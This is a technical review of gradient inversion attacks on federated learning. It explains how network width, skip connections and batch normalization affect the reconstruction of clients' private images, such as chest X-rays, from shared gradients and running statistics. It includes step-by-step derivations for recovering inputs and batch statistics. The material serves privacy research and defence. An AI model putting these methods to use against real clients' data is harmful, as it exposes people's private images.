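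The results for kernel size fit the equation counts behind exact recovery. Between any two channels, a 4-by-4 kernel has 16 weights, a 3-by-3 kernel has nine and a 1-by-1 kernel has one, so smaller kernels give the attacker fewer gradient equations. Max-pooling and ReLU discard some of their input. Du and colleagues similarly explain the padding result by arguing that the added zeros dilute the information about the image.

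But padding can also help an attacker, evidently because a border of zeros makes it easier to locate objects in the image. Geiping and colleagues compared a network that pads with zeros with one that uses circular padding, in which the left edge of the image continues at the right edge. They built the second network so that shifting the image would not change its output. An image and a shifted copy therefore give the same gradient, so an attacker cannot tell where an object was. In their example, the reconstruction from this network split the object apart, while the zero-padded network gave a fairly good image.

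ReLU and downsampling may both make recovery harder, but within the ResNet family, extra depth adds ReLUs without adding downsampling. The standard ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 both halve an image's resolution five times before the final averaging. If lost resolution is the main obstacle to recovery, ResNet-152 should not be much safer than ResNet-18.

*Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) examines a related attack, in which the attacker sees one layer's activations instead of gradients. In a 152-layer residual network, reconstruction from a deeper block with the same feature size was no harder, and sometimes slightly easier. After the feature resolution dropped to 4 by 4, reconstruction error rose with each of the last three blocks.

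A gradient attacker also sees the gradient of the first convolution, which combines the original pixels with error signals from the layers above. Later layers affect this gradient only by changing the error signals, which determine how the pixels are mixed, so they cannot simply erase the pixels from it. This weakens the argument that a long chain of lossy layers must destroy the information.

### Matching less of the gradient

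Guo and colleagues believe that attacks do poorly on complex networks because the search gets trapped more easily in local minima, where every small change to the image makes the match worse. They did not test this directly, but an experiment by Du and colleagues on GoogLeNet and Inception-v3 supports the general idea. Both networks consist largely of blocks that run convolutions of several sizes side by side. Du and colleagues compared an attack that matched the full gradient with attacks that matched the gradient of only one block.

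On GoogLeNet, the full attack had an LPIPS of 0.205. Matching only the first of these blocks, which contains 2.27 percent of the weights, improved this to 0.088, and matching only the fourth gave 0.076. On Inception-v3, the score improved from 0.267 to between 0.080 and 0.090, depending on the block. The images recovered from both networks went from unrecognizable to recognizable by the paper's threshold.

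The full gradient includes the gradient of each block, so it contains at least as much information as any one of them. The full attack must therefore have failed because of its search, at least on these two networks. Du and colleagues also blame the amount of computation needed to match the full gradient, but they further conclude that this type of block is especially prone to leak. The experiment does not establish this, because it includes no single blocks of another type, and the attack might work just as well on a single ResNet block.

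Usynin and colleagues also found that restarts helped. On every network they tested, eight searches of up to 2,000 iterations were much more likely to produce good images than one search of 12,000. On VGG networks, most reconstructions failed without the restarts. If an evaluation runs only one search per image, a network can therefore appear resistant because of an unlucky start, and this may be more likely for larger networks.

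### Width

More channels helped the attacker in the Geiping experiment, although the results varied more. Geiping and colleagues concluded that a wider network makes the attacker do more work, because the best results take several restarts, but does not make the images safer.

The August 2025 version of the study by Valadi and colleagues compares a standard ResNet-32 with a widened one, changing width but not depth. Clients trained for one pass in inference mode with batches of 16. The standard network leaked some features of the images, and the widened one gave much clearer and more detailed reconstructions. The researchers judged this difference by eye. The results show the best case for the attacker, because the researchers ran 100 trials for each setting to choose both the target and the attack's parameters, looking for the highest SSIM.

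That version of the study suggests that wide networks leak more because their gradients are more prone to memorization. But a network can leak its inputs before it has learned anything. Wang, Lee and Lei (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, prove that one gradient from a sufficiently wide network with random weights is enough to recover a whole batch. Their basic case is a two-layer, fully connected network with m hidden units and a single output,

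f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x),

where σ is the activation function. For a squared loss, and leaving out a constant factor, the gradient of the output weight aⱼ is

gⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢ σ(wⱼ · xᵢ),

where rᵢ is the network's error on image xᵢ. The attacker knows every wⱼ, so each hidden unit provides one measurement of the batch along a known random direction. The attack then has three steps:

1. In a wide network, no single unit has much influence on the errors rᵢ. The attacker can treat them as constants and the values gⱼ as samples of one function, g(w) = Σᵢ rᵢ σ(w · xᵢ).
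2. The attacker multiplies each gⱼ by a cubic polynomial in wⱼ and averages the results. By a theorem known as Stein's lemma, this estimates the average third derivative of g. It is a three-dimensional array whose entry (p, q, s) is Σᵢ cᵢ xᵢₚ xᵢ_q xᵢₛ, where the cᵢ are constants.
3. The attacker splits the array into one term per image, then recovers the images and their labels from the terms.

The method needs products of three pixels because products of two would be ambiguous. For example, with constants of 1, the products of two pixels for the two-pixel images (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to the identity matrix. The images (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) give the same matrix, up to rounding. With products of three pixels, the entry for the first pixel cubed is 1 for the first pair and about 0.71 for the second, so the attacker can tell the pairs apart. In general, the split into individual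 images is unique if the images are linearly independent.

The estimate in step 2 is an average over hidden units, so its error shrinks as width increases. The proof requires a width roughly proportional to the number of pixel values in an image (3,072 for CIFAR-10), ignoring logarithmic factors and the effect of batch size.

Wang and colleagues extend the result to deeper fully connected networks. With ReLU, a malicious server can set the earlier layers to pass the input through unchanged if they are at least twice as wide as the input. With sigmoid or tanh, the server doesn't need to modify those layers, because sufficiently wide layers with random weights are invertible with probability 1. In principle, depth then removes no information, although inverting many layers could still magnify small errors.

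The theorem does not cover the convolutions, pooling and trained weights of an ordinary ResNet. It also assumes particular weights, with every output weight equal to 1/m. Wang and colleagues note that inverting the gradient of even one example is NP-complete in general, so an efficient method that works on every network is unlikely to exist.

Width might also help recovery in convolutional networks because a wider first layer provides more gradient equations. R-CONV needs at least 114 3-by-3 filters to solve for one channel of a 32-by-32 image from gradient equations alone. If the ResNet-18 in the Geiping experiment began with a 3-by-3 convolution, as versions for small images usually do, the network with 128 channels had enough filters in that layer and the narrower ones did not. Adding blocks further from the image would not supply those equations.

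## What skip connections do to an attack

Experiments that remove skip connections suggest that these connections help an attack recover the image, even though a deeper ResNet has more of them as well as more layers. Zhu and Blaschko found that attacks became less accurate when they cut a connection that mattered for the rank, and Du and colleagues later saw the same effect in several networks. Their explanation starts with how the error signal travels backwards through the network.

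### The error signal with and without a skip connection

Consider a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, leaving out the activation function. A plain layer outputs Wx, and a residual layer outputs Wx + x. If δ is the error signal at the output, the chain rule gives the error signal at the input:

Wᵀδ for the plain layer, and (W + I)ᵀδ = Wᵀδ + δ for the residual layer,

where I is the identity matrix. With single numbers instead of matrices, the layer multiplies the signal by W without the skip connection and by W + 1 with it.

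These factors multiply across layers. If twenty layers each have a weight of 0.1 and the error signal at the top is 1, the signal that reaches the input is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, without skip connections and 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, with them.

A stronger signal can help an attacker because a weight's gradient is the error signal at the layer's output times the layer's input. For a single pixel x, the first layer's gradient is about 6.1x with skip connections and 10⁻¹⁹x without. An attacker who sees the gradient to within 0.01 can work out the pixel to within 0.002 in the first case but learns nothing in the second. With exact numbers, the attacker could recover x from either gradient by dividing by the known factor, so a vanishing signal doesn't erase the pixel but lets noise or rounding hide it. Valadi and colleagues had a similar problem with an object detector whose gradient distance varied by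 only about 10⁻¹⁰ between noise and the real image. Single-precision attacks failed for purely numerical reasons, so the researchers had to use double precision.

Du and colleagues also argue that skip connections let the gradient contain more combinations of terms. Two plain layers with weights v and w multiply the signal by vw, while two residual layers multiply it by vw + v + w + 1. More terms don't guarantee more information, since the attacker sees only their sum. However, a single zero weight blocks the signal in the plain network but not in the residual one.

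The same applies to information travelling forwards. Suppose all four entries of a 2-by-2 matrix W are 0.1. A plain layer turns the two-pixel images (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) into the same output, (0.1, 0.1). A residual layer gives (0.7, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7), so the images stay distinct. In its analysis of attacks on intermediate activations, *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* argues that skip connections make a layer closer to invertible, so information about the image fades more slowly with depth.

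The twenty-layer example exaggerates the effect in a real ResNet. A skip connection does not always strengthen the signal. With weights of −0.5, the signal shrinks equally fast with or without skip connections, and with weights of −1, the skip connections cancel it completely. The residual chain with weights of 0.1 is also identical to a plain chain with weights of 1.1, so the example compares weight sizes as much as architectures. Real residual blocks have at least two layers with a ReLU between them, so no single weight matrix can replace them and this equivalence does not hold. However, the usual ResNet applies another ReLU after the addition, which stops the signal wherever its output is zero. Pre-activation blocks leave this ReLU out. Batch normalization also keeps signals from fading in plain networks, and Kaiming He and colleagues reported that gradients in their normalized plain networks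 did not vanish.

### Cutting connections one at a time

To test the idea, Du and colleagues cut single skip connections at different positions in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 and ran the Geiping attack on each altered network. A cut at any position made recovery significantly worse than on the intact network, and some cuts pushed LPIPS above 0.1, the paper's threshold for failure. For comparison, a similar attack on an intact, untrained ResNet-18 scored 0.019 in another of their experiments, which used batches of four CIFAR-10 images.

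Two versions of the paper differ on which skip connections matter most when cut. The February 2025 version singles out connections near the image (numbers 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5). An earlier version singles out connections at both ends of ResNet-34, near the image (0, 1 and 2) and near the output (12, 14 and 15). It argues that the first group matters because early layers, and so their gradients, are more sensitive to the input, and the second because a term missing near the output affects the gradient of every layer before it.

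In the twenty-layer chain, removing any one connection changes one factor from 1.1 to 0.1, which weakens the signal at the image by the same amount wherever the cut is. Any effect of position must therefore come from something the chain leaves out, such as the activation functions or the different sizes of the layers. Early cuts do a lot of damage in both versions, so that finding is more secure than the one about late cuts.

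Du and colleagues also varied the number of connections in DenseNets, where each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, stacked as extra channels instead of added. They made two versions each of DenseNet-43 and DenseNet-53 with fewer connections. The attack easily recovered images from the original networks. Most images recovered from the first reduced version were unrecognizable, and those from the second revealed nothing.

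The DenseNet result is more dramatic but harder to interpret. Removing a stacked input usually also removes the weights that would have processed it, so the attacker loses gradient entries as well as a path for the signal. In each of these ResNets, all but three skip connections have no weights, so cutting one leaves the number of gradient entries unchanged. The other three each contain a small convolution.

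### What else a cut changes

How far the ResNet result applies to networks in actual use depends partly on training. Du and colleagues' description of their setup covers training for nine complete networks but not for the cut ones. If they trained a cut network from the start, it may have learned more slowly than the intact one. That would normally make it easier to attack, so the cut's harm to the attack would be even more striking. If neither network was trained, the comparison is fair but applies only to the first round of training. The result would be least informative if they trained the intact network and then cut a connection without retraining. Later layers would then receive inputs unlike any they had learned to process, and the attack would be tested on a damaged network that nobody would use.

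The mode of batch normalization matters for a similar reason. If someone cuts a skip connection after training, the averages stored for inference mode no longer match the activations, which can become far too large or too small. Training mode corrects much of this change in scale because it normalizes with statistics from the current batch.

Cutting a skip connection also changes how much each layer contributes to the gradient. In the twenty-layer chain with all its skip connections, every weight has the same gradient, about 6.1x. Cutting one connection leaves that layer's gradient at 6.1x but reduces the other nineteen to 0.56x. That layer then accounts for about 86 percent of the gradient's squared length, up from 5 percent. Cosine distance does not correct for this imbalance, so a search would mostly match this one layer. The other layers would still contain information, but errors in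 matching them would barely affect the score.

If real networks behave similarly, part of the damage in the ablation may come from the attack's distance measure. A fair test would let the attacker reweight the layers to restore the balance between them. Valadi and colleagues treat each layer's weight in the cosine term as an adjustable setting, and GradInversion adds up separate distances for the layers. If an attack still failed after such adjustments, that would be better evidence that cutting the connections had removed information. For now, the ablation shows that cutting connections hinders the Geiping attack, which undermines the claim that the connections are what hinders it in an intact network.

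### Following the signal through an addition

The two terms that a skip connection adds, x and F(x), are not independent unknowns. An attacker who knows the weights can compute F(x) for any guess of x, so the addition doesn't give a search more values to find. This weakens the main algebraic argument that skip connections hinder attacks, which is that the addition merges two unknowns and so stops R-GAP's layer-by-layer recovery.

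Some algebraic methods don't need to separate the sum either. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Inversion Transcript*, derive a way to work back through a residual path using the gradients of the layers at both ends. For one image and three fully connected layers without biases, suppose the network computes

z₁ = W₁x, z₂ = W₂a₁ and z₃ = W₃a₂ + Sa₁,

where a₁ and a₂ are the outputs after the activation function σ, and S holds the weights of the skip connection. With δᵢ as the error signal at zᵢ, the three weight gradients are g₁ = δ₁xᵀ, g₂ = δ₂a₁ᵀ and g₃ = δ₃a₂ᵀ. An attacker who has already recovered a₁ and a₂ proceeds as follows:

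1. Compute δ₂ = g₂a₁/‖a₁‖² and δ₃ = g₃a₂/‖a₂‖².
2. Add the signals that return along the two paths and multiply by the slope of the activation function: δ₁ = (W₂ᵀδ₂ + Sᵀδ₃) ⊙ σ′(z₁), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.
3. Recover the input as x = g₁ᵀδ₁/‖δ₁‖².

For example, let every quantity be a single number, with a₁ = 1, a₂ = 3, W₂ = 3 and S = 1, and let all the ReLUs be on. The client sends gradients of 0.5, 0.2 and 1.2. Step 1 gives δ₂ = 0.2 and δ₃ = 0.4, step 2 gives δ₁ = 3 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 1, and step 3 gives x = 0.5. An attacker who forgot the skip connection would get δ₁ = 0.6 and x = 0.83.

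The attacker never has to split z₃ into its two parts. The addition contributes one extra term, which the attacker can calculate from the gradient of the layer where the skip connection ends. This works because the gradient of a fully connected layer reveals its whole input. The merged sum becomes a problem only when a convolution has too few filters to provide enough gradient equations, because the attacker then also needs the convolution's output.

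Chen and Liu turn the derivation into an attack that doesn't require the weights or labels. The attacker injects known images into one client, collects the resulting gradients and trains a reconstruction model on 10,000 image-gradient pairs. An honest-but-curious server could instead create the pairs by running public images through the model it distributed. Because exact inversion is unstable and takes a lot of computation in large networks, the attack on ResNets replaces each inversion step with a small trained network. At the start of a skip connection, this small network also receives the gradient of the layer where the connection ends.

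The tests used a 15-layer ResNet with four blocks, each with one skip connection. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels. Learning to Invert is an earlier attack that uses the same kind of reconstruction network for every architecture.

| Attack | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping attack from noise | 11.27 | 10.75 | 9.17 |
| Learning to Invert | 19.17 | 15.32 | 14.25 |
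| Gradient Inversion Transcript | 20.38 | 15.53 | 14.42 |
| Learning to Invert, then the Geiping attack | 30.86 | 20.48 | 15.38 |
| Gradient Inversion Transcript, then the Geiping attack | 31.25 | 31.34 | 16.78 |

Following the architecture improved the first estimate on the ResNet by only 0.2 decibels, so the derivation alone had little practical value. On CIFAR-10, the combined attack recovered images from the ResNet as well as from LeNet, although the same search had failed on both when it started from noise. The ResNet's gradients therefore evidently contained most of the image despite its four additions. The attack still recovered ImageNet photographs poorly.

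These results don't isolate the effect of skip connections, because Chen and Liu did not test the same ResNet without them. In their tests, the Geiping attack reached only 11 decibels on LeNet, compared with 18 in the original paper, so the table probably overstates how much the trained starting point added. The combined attack also requires an attacker who can repeatedly query clients for gradients.

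Skip connections could still protect data indirectly, by making very deep networks trainable. A working 152-layer classifier almost certainly has them, along with batch normalization, repeated downsampling and average pooling. It has usually also been trained to an accuracy at which its gradients leak less. Networks in use that have skip connections therefore tend to be more resistant to inversion, even if removing the connections from a given network would make it harder to attack.

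### Retrained networks and a different attack

*On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks* (Koh, Ho and colleagues, 2024) avoids several of the problems with the ablation. The researchers removed skip connections, retrained each altered network with the original settings and compared networks of similar accuracy. Their attacker has a trained face classifier but no client gradients. The attacker uses an image generator trained on other faces to search for a picture that the classifier confidently assigns to a chosen person. Attack accuracy is the share of these pictures that a separate classifier assigns to the same person.

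ResNets and DenseNets have four stages, each at a different resolution. Koh and colleagues removed the skip connections from one stage at a time, except the third, where removing them reduced the network's accuracy too much. The table gives attack accuracy in percent for part of their main experiment.

| Network | Intact | Stage 1 removed | Stage 2 removed | Stage 4 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
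| ResNet-50 | 82.8 | 73.2 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 83.0 | 74.8 | 78.8 | 58.7 |
| DenseNet-161 | 74.9 | 55.4 | 59.3 | 20.7 |
| DenseNet-169 | 77.2 | 61.0 | 51.9 | 6.8 |

Removing skip connections hindered the attack every time, and removing those in the last stage generally hindered it most. ResNet-34 may be an exception, because the paper gives two figures for attack accuracy without the connections in stage 4 (the last), 80.6 and 71.9 percent, and the first is higher than the 77.9 percent without those in stage 2.

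Some of the largest drops in attack accuracy partly reflect worse classifiers. Without its last-stage connections, DenseNet-169 recognized only 72.1 percent of faces, down from 94.3 percent, while ResNet-101 fell only from 94.9 to 92.4 percent. When Koh and colleagues compared networks at equal accuracy, removing the last-stage connections still lowered attack accuracy by about 10 to 15 percentage points for networks with additive connections and 30 to 35 for DenseNets. They found similar drops with three other attacks and on a set of dog photographs.

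When the researchers weakened the skip connections in ResNet-101's last stage by multiplying their signal by 0.2, attack accuracy was 71.1 percent, between the results for the intact network and for complete removal. This makes it less likely that removing the connections mattered only because it disrupted the network in some unrelated way.

Koh and colleagues attribute the effect to backpropagation. Their formula for a residual block contains the same extra term as the one for gradient inversion, and they argue that the direct path gives the attacker's search a better signal. Two of their own results complicate this explanation. After they removed the last-stage connections, the search still found pictures that the classifier assigned to the target with a probability close to 1, but many of these looked like someone else. The search was still meeting its objective, so the problem was that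 pictures of the wrong person could now meet it too.

The other result comes from a training scheme meant to preserve accuracy. The researchers trained ResNet-101 with all its skip connections for five epochs (passes over the data), then removed those in the last stage and trained for another 95. Attack accuracy was 77.3 percent, compared with 58.7 percent for a network that never had last-stage connections. Neither network had them during the attack, so a direct path for the attacker's signal cannot explain the difference. Early training with the connections must have made the weights more vulnerable, though the network trained this way was also slightly more accurate.

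Koh and colleagues also tested RepVGG, which trains a network with skip connections and then folds them into ordinary convolutions without changing the function the network computes. Folding barely changed attack accuracy on any version they tested. On one, accuracy went from 85.2 percent to 86.1 percent. Folding would not hinder gradient inversion either where a skip connection spans a single linear layer, because the folded layer, with weights W + I, has the same weight gradient as the original, δxᵀ.

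The sizes of these effects don't carry over to gradient inversion, where the attacker needs one particular photograph instead of a convincing likeness and can use the gradients of every layer. Koh and colleagues note that model inversion tends to work better on more accurate classifiers, whereas gradient matching usually works best before a network has learned much. Skip connections in the last stage matter most for model inversion, but early ones matter in both versions of the gradient inversion ablation. For both attacks, researchers need to retrain the altered networks and compare them at equal accuracy, because some of the effect of a skip connection comes from the weights a network learns while it has one.

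## Batch normalization and the order of layers

Whether a ResNet-18 leaks recognizable images can depend on how the client runs its batch normalization layers. In the August 2025 version of their study, Valadi and colleagues recovered images from a standard ResNet-18 when the client computed its update in inference mode, which normalizes with stored averages, but not when it used training mode, which normalizes with the mean and variance of the current batch. The network's depth, width and skip connections were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

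### The error signal in each mode

A single channel has n activations a₁, …, aₙ, one for each position in each image of the batch. Ignoring the tiny constant ε, the layer computes âᵢ = (aᵢ − μ)/σ and outputs γâᵢ + β. The derivative of the loss with respect to âᵢ, written dᵢ, is γ times the derivative with respect to that output.

In inference mode, μ and σ are fixed numbers, and the signal passed back is

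∂L/∂aᵢ = dᵢ/σ.

The layer only rescales the signal. In training mode, changing one activation also changes μ and σ, and through them every other output in the channel. The signal becomes

∂L/∂aᵢ = (dᵢ − d̄ − âᵢ · c)/σ,

where d̄ is the average of all the dⱼ and c is the average of all the products dⱼâⱼ.

The extra terms are present even if the batch holds a single image, because the averages run over its positions. Suppose a channel has the four activations (1, 1, 3, 3), so μ is 2 and σ is 1, and only the first position receives an error signal, with d = (0.4, 0, 0, 0). An inference-mode layer with the same stored μ and σ passes back (0.4, 0, 0, 0). In training mode, d̄ is 0.1 and c is −0.1, so the layer passes back (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0). This halves the first position's signal and gives the second position a signal it did not have. With several images in the batch, the same terms link every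 image to all the others, so a bad guess at one image disturbs the signals for the rest.

The subtraction occurs because adding the same amount to every activation, or stretching them all around their mean, leaves the training-mode output unchanged. The backpropagated signal therefore has no component along either change. As a result, some information is missing from the gradient. In a standard ResNet-18, the first convolution has no bias and feeds straight into batch normalization. If every pixel value in the batch doubles, the convolution's outputs, their mean and their standard deviation all double too, so the normalized result stays the same for any weights. The two batches have the same gradient, apart from the effect of ε, so an attacker can't tell from it how strong the contrast was. An attacker who only wants a recognizable picture doesn't need to know the contrast, so this missing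 information can't be why attacks fail.

Valadi and colleagues attribute the attacks' failure to the links between activations. In the August 2025 version of their paper, they describe many attempts in which the attacker knew the exact batch statistics and used the same backward formula as the client, but still recovered nothing meaningful. They conclude that these links fundamentally obstruct attacks that work in inference mode. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Software can compute the extra terms for any candidate image, so the terms complicate the search but the image may still be recoverable, and in the same study the researchers recover images from another version of ResNet-18 in training mode.

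### Why inference-mode results may not carry over

In most early attacks on residual networks, the attacker normalized each guess exactly as the client normalized the real image, which an attacker in practice often could not do. According to Valadi and colleagues, most studies run both the client and the attacker in inference mode. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, describe the public code of the Geiping attack slightly differently, as giving the attacker the mean and variance of the client's private batch along with the gradient.

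Attacks on untrained networks benefit even more. A new batch normalization layer usually stores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with γ set to 1 and β to 0. In inference mode, such a layer passes its input through unchanged, so an untrained ResNet in this mode is in effect a ResNet without normalization.

Geiping and colleagues' results are evidence about clients who train with fixed batch normalization statistics, although they presented their attack as a threat to trained deep networks in general. Some object detectors, for example, keep their batch normalization layers frozen. Huang and colleagues add that shallow networks may not need batch normalization, and that some deep ones replace it with a carefully chosen initialization. For an ordinary ResNet trained in the usual way, the early results are closer to an upper limit on what the attack can recover.

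### Matching the statistics

An attacker who doesn't know the client's batch statistics can normalize each batch of guesses by its own mean and variance, as the client's network would, and penalize guesses whose statistics look wrong. GradInversion brought this idea to gradient inversion with the penalty

N(x) = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x) − mₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σ²ₗ(x) − vₗ‖.

Here μₗ(x) and σ²ₗ(x) are the channel means and variances that the guessed batch x produces at layer l, and mₗ and vₗ are the attacker's targets for them. The best targets are the client's own batch statistics. If those are unavailable, the attacker can use the network's stored averages, which describe the training data as a whole.

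Yin and colleagues took the penalty from DeepInversion, an earlier method that synthesizes images from a trained network without using any gradient. They also ran DeepInversion on their ImageNet test for comparison. Its images looked fairly realistic but bore little resemblance to the client's photographs, and its LPIPS of 0.728 was worse than GradInversion's with or without the exact batch statistics. The penalty can produce plausible images on its own, so a plausible image recovered with it is not in itself a sign of leakage.

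Huang and colleagues tested how much the attacker's knowledge matters, using ResNet-18 and the cosine distance of the Geiping attack. They compared three attackers:

- One knows the exact mean and variance of the client's batch at every layer.
- Another treats the stored averages as if they were the batch's statistics and normalizes every guess with them.
- The last normalizes each guess by its own statistics and uses the stored averages only as targets in the penalty.

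On 16 CIFAR-10 images, normalizing with the stored averages gave poor reconstructions. The penalty gave much better ones, though they lacked some details that the attacker who knew the exact statistics recovered. On a single ImageNet photograph, the penalty produced nothing recognizable, even though the researchers chose the photograph that had come out best in their set and kept the best of five attempts.

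The scores on 50 CIFAR-10 images are less dramatic. The table gives LPIPS scores (lower is better for the attacker) for an attacker who knows the batch statistics and one who doesn't. Both know the labels.

| Batch size | Statistics known, average | Statistics unknown, average | Statistics known, best image | Statistics unknown, best image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
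| 32 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

Hiding the statistics changed the averages by 0.08 and 0.03, no more than the typical spread between images (about 0.1). The best reconstructions worsened by more. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that hiding the statistics substantially weakens the attack rests largely on those reconstructions and on the ImageNet photograph.

### Recovering the batch statistics from the running statistics

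A client may give its batch statistics away without meaning to. During training, each batch normalization layer keeps running statistics for later use in inference mode, and updates them after every batch by the rule

new = (1 − m) · old + m · batch,

where m is called the momentum. If the client returns the updated running statistics along with its weights, the server's operator knows both the new value and the old one, which the server sent out. Rearranging the rule gives

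batch = (new − (1 − m) · old)/m.

Suppose the momentum is 0.1 and a channel's running mean goes from 0.50 to 0.53. The attacker can then compute the exact mean of the client's batch as (0.53 − 0.9 × 0.50)/0.1 = 0.80. Dividing by 0.1 also multiplies any error by ten, so if the client had rounded 0.53 to 0.5, the attacker would have computed 0.50 instead.

The attacker multiplies the recovered variance by (n − 1)/n, because PyTorch, the software Valadi and colleagues used, divides by n when it normalizes a batch but by n − 1 when it updates the running variance. If the running variance goes from 1.00 to 1.02, the formula gives 1.2 before this correction. For a single CIFAR-10 image in a late layer with 4 by 4 positions, n is 16, so the client used a variance of 1.125. In early layers, n is in the thousands and the correction makes little difference.

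A standard ResNet-18 normalizes 4,800 channels, so the mean and variance of each channel provide 9,600 numbers about the batch in addition to the gradient. These numbers restore the overall contrast that the training-mode gradient lacks. They are not enough to identify an image on their own, because each one is an average over positions and many different images share it.

The recovery is exact only if the client takes a single step. Suppose it takes two, on batches with means of 0.80 and 0.40. The running mean goes from 0.50 to 0.53 and then to 0.517. An attacker who assumed a single step would calculate a batch mean of 0.67, which matches neither batch. One who knew there were two steps would learn only that the second mean plus 0.9 times the first is 1.12, which is one equation with two unknowns.

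Clients can also choose not to share the running statistics. Huang and colleagues recommend this, and it is the most realistic of the settings Valadi and colleagues consider. However, each client then has its own version of the normalization layers, so the participants no longer share one complete model.

### A one-image client in a medical network

*Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first attack designed for clients that update their running statistics. The team, from NVIDIA, included several of GradInversion's developers. They simulated hospitals that trained a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and repeated the experiment with color photographs of the retina. Eight clients had between 8 and 512 training images and used batches of 4 or 8, while a ninth had a single image.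 In each of 100 rounds, every client made one pass over its data in training mode.

The attack copies the client's normalization as closely as it can. It starts from the current global model, applies the client's weight and running-statistics updates with a momentum of 0.1, and then searches for images that match both the update and the statistics. The search begins from the average of many X-rays in another public dataset instead of from noise. In the published formula, the penalty pulls the guess towards the updated running values (0.53 in the example above) rather than the batch mean (0.80), so the attack may not have used all the available information.

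An attack that starts from an average X-ray will score fairly well before it has learned anything. The average had an SSIM of 0.37 with the ninth client's image. Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore measured leakage by how far a reconstruction improved on that starting point:

(SSIM of reconstruction − SSIM of average image)/SSIM of average image.

By this measure, only the one-image client leaked. Its reconstruction was closer to its own X-ray than to any other client's images. Reconstructions from the other clients looked increasingly like real X-rays in later rounds, but none matched a training image. The researchers attribute these failures partly to errors in the estimated statistics, which build up as a client works through more batches. This buildup cannot fully explain the failures, because one of the safe clients had eight images and a batch size of eight, so it took a single step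 per round, like the client that leaked. Mixing eight images in one gradient was evidently enough to stop the attack.

Training made this attack more effective, the opposite of what Du and colleagues found with the Geiping attack. The attack reconstructed the one-image client's X-ray better in later rounds, and a pretrained network was more likely to give a recognizable image than one trained from scratch. Hatamizadeh and colleagues suggest that the network had learned more useful features by the later rounds. This would make sense for an attack that relies on matching statistics, because the statistics of well-trained features describe an image in more detail than those of random features.

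Valadi and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that the success of the earlier training-mode attacks had depended on particular architectures, such as those that normalize before convolution, or on highly structured images, such as some medical scans. They also objected to experiments that initialize the running statistics to 0 and 1 and update them only once before the attack. The client's private batch then influences these statistics much more than it would in a network with a long training history, and the attacker can use them to compute the batch's statistics exactly.

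The NVIDIA paper predates this criticism, but its experiments address part of it. Its networks were pretrained and then trained for up to 100 rounds, so their running statistics did reflect earlier training. The researchers also tested the X-ray average and the statistics penalty separately. The attack still worked on the one-image client without the average, though the result lacked what they call "anatomical coherence", but it failed without the client's updated statistics. The structure of chest X-rays therefore helped the attack but was not the only reason it worked. The objection about structured images still has some force, however, because the researchers did not try everyday photographs, which vary much more than X-rays or retinas.

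The result also appears to be a counterexample to another statement in the August 2025 version, that nobody had yet shown a successful attack in training mode on a network without pre-activation normalization. Hatamizadeh and colleagues cite the original ResNet design, which normalizes after each convolution. However, a client with one X-ray is an extreme case.

### Normalizing before or after the convolution

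The original residual block is post-activation. Its main branch applies a convolution, normalization and ReLU, then a second convolution and normalization. The block then adds the skip connection and applies a final ReLU. In a pre-activation block, the main branch applies normalization and then ReLU before each of its two convolutions, and the block ends with the addition.

Valadi and colleagues attacked both versions of ResNet-18 in training mode, using batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images. The attack combines cosine distance, total variation and the statistics penalty, and the 2026 revision reports results for three sources of statistics. The SSIM was 0.054 on the pre-activation network and 0.041 on the post-activation one when the attack used the exact batch statistics, computed from the client's running statistics. It was 0.040 and 0.024 with statistics estimated from other batches of the same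 dataset, and 0.030 and 0.013 with the third source.

All six scores are very low. In the X-ray experiments, even images with an SSIM of about 0.5 could be unrecognizable. Yet the August 2025 version describes the pre-activation images, which scored 0.054, as "visually near-perfect", which is hard to reconcile with that score. One possible explanation is that the attack returned the batch in a different order, so some reconstructions were scored against the wrong originals.

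Valadi and colleagues judged the reconstructions by eye. They counted the pre-activation result, with a score of 0.040, as a success because several of the 16 images were partly accurate, and the post-activation result, with a score of 0.041, as a failure. The scores rank the three sources in the expected order within each network, but the evidence that layer order matters is mostly visual.

The post-activation images contained repeated patterns. The August 2025 version suggests that these may be a hint that the gradients still held information a better attack might extract. The patterns could also come from the statistics penalty, which can produce structure unrelated to the client's images, as it did in DeepInversion.

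The result without the client's statistics favors the attacker in one respect. In the August 2025 description, the researchers estimated the statistics from several batches of other images and kept the estimate that led to a successful reconstruction, usually judged by a high SSIM. A real attacker cannot compute SSIM, so choosing the right estimate would be harder. The same version suggests that the attack works best with a medium batch size, because the statistics of a very small batch vary too much to guess and a large batch, though its statistics are predictable, has too many images to separate.

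#### Why the order might matter

The August 2025 version gives two reasons why pre-activation networks leak more. One is that their normalization updates may expose more about the data. This could apply when the client shares its running statistics, but the pre-activation network also leaked more when the client kept those statistics private, so it can't be the full explanation.

The other reason concerns the backward pass. When normalization follows a convolution, the error signal passes through the training-mode formula before it reaches that convolution, and according to the August 2025 version, the extra terms in the formula obscure the gradient of the convolution's weights. In a pre-activation block, the second convolution leads directly to the addition, so part of its error signal arrives along the skip connection without passing through normalization in that block. This argument covers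 only one of the two convolutions in each of ResNet-18's eight blocks, because the first convolution in a pre-activation block still has normalization right after it.

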